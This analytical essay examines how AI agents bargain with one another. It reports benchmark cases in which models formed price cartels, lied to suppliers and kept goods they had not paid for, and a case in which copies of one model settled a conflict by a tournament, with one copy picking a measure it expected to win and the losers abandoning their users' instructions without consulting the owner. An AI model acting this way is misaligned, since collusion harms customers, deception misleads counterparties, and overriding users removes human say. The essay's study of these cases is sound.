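| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
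| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

Opus 5 lost the most by moving to the Arena, despite its cartels, wholesale business and broken promises. None of the three September models colluded, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. On average, the three still finished their games with about $26,600 combined, compared with about $17,600 for the July group. A group of sellers evidently didn't need a cartel to do well, though this doesn't prove that cartels lose money, since newer models may simply be better at finding cheap stock.

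GPT-5.5 averaged $7,524 on its own, far less than Opus 4.7's $10,937, but it beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena in April. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, noted that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Distill Intelligence, summarizing Andon Labs' posts, says that misconduct did not lead to better outcomes.

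Staying out of a cartel can be profitable. If two sellers hold their price at $2.15, a third that never joined can charge $2.14 and make $192 a day while they do, without breaking any promise. GPT-5.5 may have gained this way from rivals that kept their prices high, though Andon Labs did not test this explanation. Opus 4.8, which also lost to GPT-5.5, priced its Coke well above the competition and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped.

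Dishonest agents can also win. GPT-6 Sol won three of its four Arena games in September, and it was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it had not paid for. All three September models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 refused to fix prices with rivals, but it told a new supplier that its previous supplier had charged about a fifth less than the real price.

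These samples are small, and the models often recognised that the games were simulations. Some used this to excuse what they did. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. It isn't clear that a model would allow itself the same things when running a real shop.

### When a truce lasts at others' expense

In the conflicting-orders experiment, a truce benefited nearly everyone because it stopped the damage and returned the decision to a human. In a market, though, a truce between sellers costs customers money. If competition would otherwise push the price down to $1.50, an agreement at $2.15 costs customers an extra $195 a day on 300 bottles. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the agreement by cutting its price to $2.14, and customers paid a little less as a result.

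Even on a shared computer, a truce between agents can leave some users worse off. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 settled their dispute with a contest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions.

The skills that help agents make a good truce, such as proposing clear terms and noticing breaches, are just as useful in a cartel. But a developer can apparently reduce collusion without resorting to a less capable model. Opus 5 joined cartels in every Arena game in the summer, while Opus 5.5 joined none in its games that September. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5 when each ran alone, but refusing to collude can't explain that difference, because a model running alone has no rivals to collude with.

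Market operators can also make the truce harder to hold. Hiding prices from rivals for a week would raise the smallest workable δ for three sellers from 0.66 to 0.94, but patient sellers could still keep the truce. A penalty works better, because a 1% chance each day of a $6,500 fine would cancel a seller's whole $65 profit from the agreement. Some models already respond to this kind of risk. Opus 4.8, for example, once turned down a deal because colluding was "probably against the rules". In the July games, the management received complaints but never acted on them, so the agents had nothing to fear from it.

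## Can an agent win by writing rules that look fair?

In Anthropic's conflicting-orders experiment, three copies of Claude Mythos 5 were told to rewrite a shared program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. In several runs, they ended their fight over the program by holding a tournament. They agreed to compare the program's performance in each language and keep the best version. According to Inc. Russia, all three agreed in advance to give way if they lost, even though that meant abandoning their own users' instructions. In the run that Anthropic describes, Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript copies handed over the codebase.

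The Rust copy had expected this. In its private reasoning, it called the contest "self-serving but genuinely principled" and its "honest best path to a legitimate cutover" (the switch to the new version). It looked for measures that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept but would probably favour Rust. It also told itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

Anthropic doesn't say how many of Mythos 5's 120 runs included a tournament, and it quotes a slanted measure from only one run. Inc. Russia reports slanted measures in several runs, which goes further than Anthropic's account. The episode is therefore good evidence that a model can come up with this tactic, but it doesn't show how often one will.

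### Choosing a measure, choosing a winner

A rule works as a bargaining move whenever someone can predict what it will produce. Suppose the three versions of the program compare like this:

| Measure | Rust | Go | TypeScript | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests handled per second | 9,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 | Rust |
| Seconds to build a new version | 90 | 6 | 20 | Go |
| Staff who know the language | 2 | 5 | 12 | TypeScript |

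All three measures matter to someone who runs software, and none mentions a language. But a copy that knows these figures can get the codebase by persuading the others to accept its measure. This is easier than demanding the codebase outright, because the others need a reason to reject a speed test. A measure also supplies the kind of principle that Schelling thought made a demand more convincing.

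Agents can have reason to accept an unfair rule if each of them would do better under it than by carrying on without it. If the Go copy has a 5% chance of finishing its task while the fight continues and a 10% chance of winning a speed test, it should accept the test, even if it can see that the test favours Rust. Drawing lots would give it a 33% chance, but perhaps nobody proposed that. The losers' acceptance therefore doesn't show that the Rust copy fooled them, and Anthropic doesn't report whether they noticed that the test favoured Rust.

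### Fair splits that disagree

Programming languages can be tested, but agents dividing something have to choose among several mathematical rules for fairness. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. B's user can't use more than 50 units.

Nash's solution picks the split with the largest product of gains, which is 50 each, since 50 × 50 is 2,500 and 60 × 40 is 2,400. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 100 units for A and 50 for B. There are enough units to give each side two thirds of its maximum, so A gets about 67 and B about 33.

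B can defend Nash's answer by pointing out that the two would have split the units evenly without the limit. The limit only rules out splits that give B more than 50, which they wouldn't have chosen anyway. Under one of Nash's conditions, removing such deals shouldn't change the outcome. A can reply that B is asking for everything it could use while leaving A with half of what it wants.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proved that a different set of four conditions also determines exactly one solution. It dropped Nash's condition about removed deals and required instead that a player should never lose because its options have improved. Nash's solution can break this requirement. Suppose players A and B can have 75 each, either can have 100 while the other gets nothing, or they can hold a lottery between these outcomes. Both solutions give them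 75 each. A new option then appears that gives A 100 and B 70. Whatever A gets, B can now do at least as well as before, but Nash's solution is now the new option, so B drops to 70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both about 77.

A could go further by proposing that the parties measure what each gives up from its ideal outcome, rather than what each gains over having no deal. *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* (Nalebuff, 2019) shows that Nash's own conditions can then produce a different split. In the example with 100 units, each side would give up 25, leaving A with 75 and B with 25.

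| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 67 | 33 |
| Equal sacrifice | 75 | 25 |

If A's user had the limit instead, A and B could each use the other's argument. Nalebuff took part in a real negotiation of this kind, over $5 million in savings his company could make by buying ingredients through a partner 2,000 times its size. The partner said money mattered less to it, so it needed $4 million to benefit as much as the small company would from $1 million. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the partner, it could easily give up the $4 million. Experiments don't settle which argument people find fairer. Of two older studies Nalebuff cites, one found results closer to equal sacrifices and the other found mostly equal gains.

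### When both agents are principled

An agent's choice of fairness principle can cause trouble even when it isn't cynical. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when developers train agents separately, each with its own idea of a fair outcome. Its simplest example has two agents choosing between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. They get nothing unless they choose the same one. The table gives A's payoff first.

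| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the highest total payoff, 5. Stravinsky is best for the worse-off player, since both players get 2. A coin toss between the concerts gives A an average of 3 and B an average of 1.5. These payoffs have the largest product, so the coin toss is the Nash bargaining solution. If one agent is built to maximise the total and the other to protect the worse-off player, they will go to different concerts and both get nothing, although each is following a reasonable principle.

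The researchers trained small learning agents on repeated rounds of this game and on a more complex one in which two agents moved around a grid collecting coins. They then paired agents that had not trained together. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, these pairs typically cooperated. In the bargaining games, the pairs did somewhat worse even if they shared an idea of fairness, and much worse if they didn't. When a partner in the coin game tried to follow a different fair rule, some agents also mistook this for cheating and punished it.

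*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that an outcome one agent considers fair can look like exploitation to the other, even when both know every payoff.

Stastny and colleagues tried more flexible agents, which had a list of acceptable principles and switched to another if their partner seemed to be following a different one. These agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. But an agent that accepts either of two principles always ends up following its partner's when the partner accepts only one, which can leave it worse off. In the example with 100 units, an A that accepts any respectable rule would get 50 from a B that insists on Nash, while a stubborn A facing a flexible B could get 75.

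These agents were much simpler than language models and couldn't discuss their disagreement. Language models can discuss theirs, but each side may have an equally good argument for the rule it prefers.

### People who believe their own case

People tend to find a rule more convincing when it benefits them. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which volunteers were randomly assigned to play the plaintiff or defendant in a lawsuit. Both sides read the same case materials as a judge, then predicted the judge's award. Volunteers' predictions tended to favour their own side, and this bias made settlement less likely. A field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania also found self-serving judgements of fairness.

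Each side gave more weight to the facts that helped it and believed the conclusion it reached, so the cause was bias rather than dishonesty. Babcock and Loewenstein also report that correcting the bias reduced the number of failed negotiations.

Unlike these volunteers, the Rust copy wrote down that its proposal was self-serving. That may make it easier to bargain with than a sincere believer. An agent that knows its rule is one of several can trade it for something else, whereas one that thinks the rule is simply fair will see any concession as giving in to injustice. But a sincere believer has no reason to hide anything.

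### Fairness in language models' reasoning

A rule that looks fair helps its author only if the other agents care about fairness. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found that fairness was central to how Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned about two repeated games.

In one experiment, agents bid for network capacity, and each gets a share proportional to its bid. Suppose two agents each value the whole capacity at 2. If both bid 0.5, each gets half and gains 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but gains 0.9. Agents told to consider only the current round reached the equilibrium, where both bid 0.5. When their instructions covered ten rounds and they were told that everyone would gain from lower bids, the agents cut their bids and approached the best combined result.

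In one run, an agent bid 0.1 while its opponent bid 0.2, so the agent gained only 0.57. It decided to stay at 0.1 and invite the opponent to match it, which would equalise their profits. If the opponent had stayed at 0.2, a bid of about 0.43 would have earned the agent 0.94 in the next round.

The other game was a version of Cournot's market, in which each firm chooses how much to produce. Yao and colleagues described the agents' behaviour with a formula for what each seemed to maximise:

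own profit + θ × others' profits − (γ/2) × (difference in output)²

Here θ is the weight an agent puts on the other firms' profits, and γ measures how much it dislikes producing a different amount from them. With more than two firms, the last term adds up the squared differences. Over five rounds, two firms cut their output from 5 units each to 3.75, which raised each firm's profit from 25 to about 28, and θ rose from 0 to 1. When the researchers made one firm overproduce, the other retaliated, then forgave it after it cut back. Cooperation faded near the end of the game, and both weights were zero in the final round.

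The agents in these games sent no messages, so the study isn't direct evidence that a rival can persuade them by appealing to fairness. The instructions for the capacity game also recommended cooperation and explained how to signal it. And the agents abruptly stopped treating each other equally when one valued the good much more than the other.

The reasoning does suggest which appeals might work. When the agents didn't know what the others wanted, they assumed the others wanted the same thing they did. An agent that assumes this might accept an even split of 100 units without asking how many each side could use. B would then get Nash's answer without defending it, by not mentioning its limit.

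### Was the Rust copy manipulative?

A proposal isn't manipulative just because the agent making it wants to win. Everyone who bargains proposes terms that suit them, and Nalebuff's company argued for equal sacrifices because that split favoured it. If self-interest disqualified a rule, the three copies could never have agreed on one, since each preferred the measure by which it would win.

To test whether the rule was a good one, we can ask whether the program's owner would choose it without knowing which language would win. The contest could easily pass this test, since it is sensible to want performance from software that serves many users. It would fail if the owner cared mostly about hiring people to maintain the program. The copies settled this among themselves instead of asking the owner, who could answer in a sentence.

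The attempt to look neutral is harder to defend. Bargainers usually don't have to reveal their motives. A house seller needn't mention the lowest price they would take, but everyone knows the asking price is meant to benefit the seller. Presenting a test as neutral invites the others to check it less carefully than they would a demand. The Rust copy worried about how its choice would look, which suggests it expected the others to object if they knew how it had chosen.

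Still, the agent hid little, because it is common knowledge that Rust programs tend to run fast, and the other two copies were the same model with the same training. It would be worse if an agent tried many measures in secret and proposed one that it won. Suppose each measure is equally likely to favour any of the three languages, independently of the other measures. An agent that proposes a measure without testing it wins a third of the time. An agent that can test five first will find at least one it wins 87% of the time, and one that can test ten will do so 98% of the time. In every case, the other agents see only a reasonable-looking measure. They could protect themselves by asking which measures the proposer had tested and what the results were.

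On this account, the Rust copy's motive was ordinary and its rule was at least defensible, but it presented the rule in a mildly deceptive way. The copy's own phrase, "self-serving but genuinely principled", describes the rule fairly but leaves out how the copy presented it.

### Choosing rules before anyone knows who they favour

If A and B had to choose a rule before learning whose user had the limit of 50, they would have little reason to disagree. Each would get 50 under Nash's rule and an even chance of 67 or 33 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which also averages 50. Cautious users would both prefer Nash's rule because it removes the risk. In the concert game, two agents that didn't yet know their roles would both prefer Bach, which would give each an average of 2.5 instead of 2.

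This approach also fits Babcock and Loewenstein's explanation of bias, since people who don't yet have a side can't favour the evidence that supports it. Agents usually have their instructions from the start, though, so a developer or market operator would have to set the rules beforehand. That developer or operator may not be neutral. For example, a company whose agents mostly sell knows which side it will be on when it helps write a marketplace's rules.

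### One divides, the other chooses

Children often share a cake by having one cut it and the other pick a piece, which gives the cutter a reason to make the pieces equal. If A and B divided the 100 units this way, each would get 50, whoever did the cutting. That is Nash's answer, so A could object that the procedure itself favours B.

The method can also reward the writer when the goods differ. In the earlier example, the bicycle, lamp and desk are worth 60, 30 and 10 points to A and 10, 40 and 50 to B. If A knows B's values, it can put the bicycle and lamp in one pile and the desk in the other. Both piles are worth 50 to B, so adding a dollar to the desk is enough to make B choose it, and A gets 90. If B divides, it can put the bicycle alone in one pile. A takes that pile for 60 points, and B gets 90. Each therefore prefers to be the divider.

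The copies in the tournament couldn't use this method directly, because a copy with orders to use Rust gains nothing by choosing the Go version.

### Drawing lots

Drawing lots avoids the problem of who writes the rule. Stastny and colleagues note that when two agents are in the same position in a game, every impartial principle leads to a fair coin toss. Agents can draw lots without trusting each other. Three copies of an agent, for example, could each publish a scrambled version of a secret number, so that none could change its number later without the others noticing. They would then reveal their numbers, and the remainder after dividing the sum by three would determine the winner. They would also need to agree that a copy that refuses to reveal its number loses.

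But a lottery ignores quality. Suppose the Rust version would be worth 100 units to the program's owner, the Go version 70 and the TypeScript version 40. A lottery gives the owner 70 on average, while the self-serving speed test gives 100. As a compromise, each copy could propose a measure, and a lottery could pick one of the three. No copy could then control the outcome, and the winner would at least be the best on the chosen measure.

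### Asking someone outside

Many copies in Anthropic's experiment did ask a human to decide. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on the experiment, argues that software outside the agents' control should be able to stop them and call in a human, and that agents shouldn't decide among themselves whether they have done what a user wanted. It describes two of the three users as losing out in the tournament. At least two had to lose because the orders were incompatible, but the tournament denied the users a say in who lost.

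A referee also needs real authority. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of agents built a computer game, and making one agent the chief executive changed little. According to the commentary, this was because the agent had only a title, with no power to cancel work or control a budget.

A referee who decides only the procedure can still determine the result. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) describes a bargaining procedure that leads to Nash's solution if the players can't revise their claims and to Kalai and Smorodinsky's if they can revise them freely. In the example with 100 units, the referee's decision on whether to allow revisions would be worth about 17 units. This is a reason to choose a referee with no stake in the result, and to have the referee consider results as well as procedure.

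### Writing a slant and noticing one

Greater capability probably helps with both. Anthropic reports tournaments only for Mythos 5, which also did best at detecting lies in a separate test. In that test, a model made a series of decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict the honest scouts. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose routes with about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

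A slanted rule is harder to catch than a lie because it need not contain anything false, so the reader has to ask who gains from it. Anthropic concludes that every model it tested understands that sources have their own incentives but is not inclined to act on this knowledge without prompting. If so, a user might get some protection by telling an agent to work out who would gain from any proposed rule before accepting it.

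Noticing the slant only helps if the agent then speaks up. In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and only individual members knew the decisive facts. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A Go copy that knew the owner's staff couldn't maintain Rust would be in a similar position, because it would have to raise the point after the other two had already agreed on a speed test.

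These results suggest that a weak agent is most at risk when it faces a strong one. The strong agent can test more measures before proposing one and argue better for its choice, while the weak agent is less likely to question that choice. Equally strong agents may all see that a measure is slanted and still accept it, because accepting it is better for them than continuing to fight. A lottery among measures proposed by all sides would help in both cases, since it doesn't require anyone to notice the slant.
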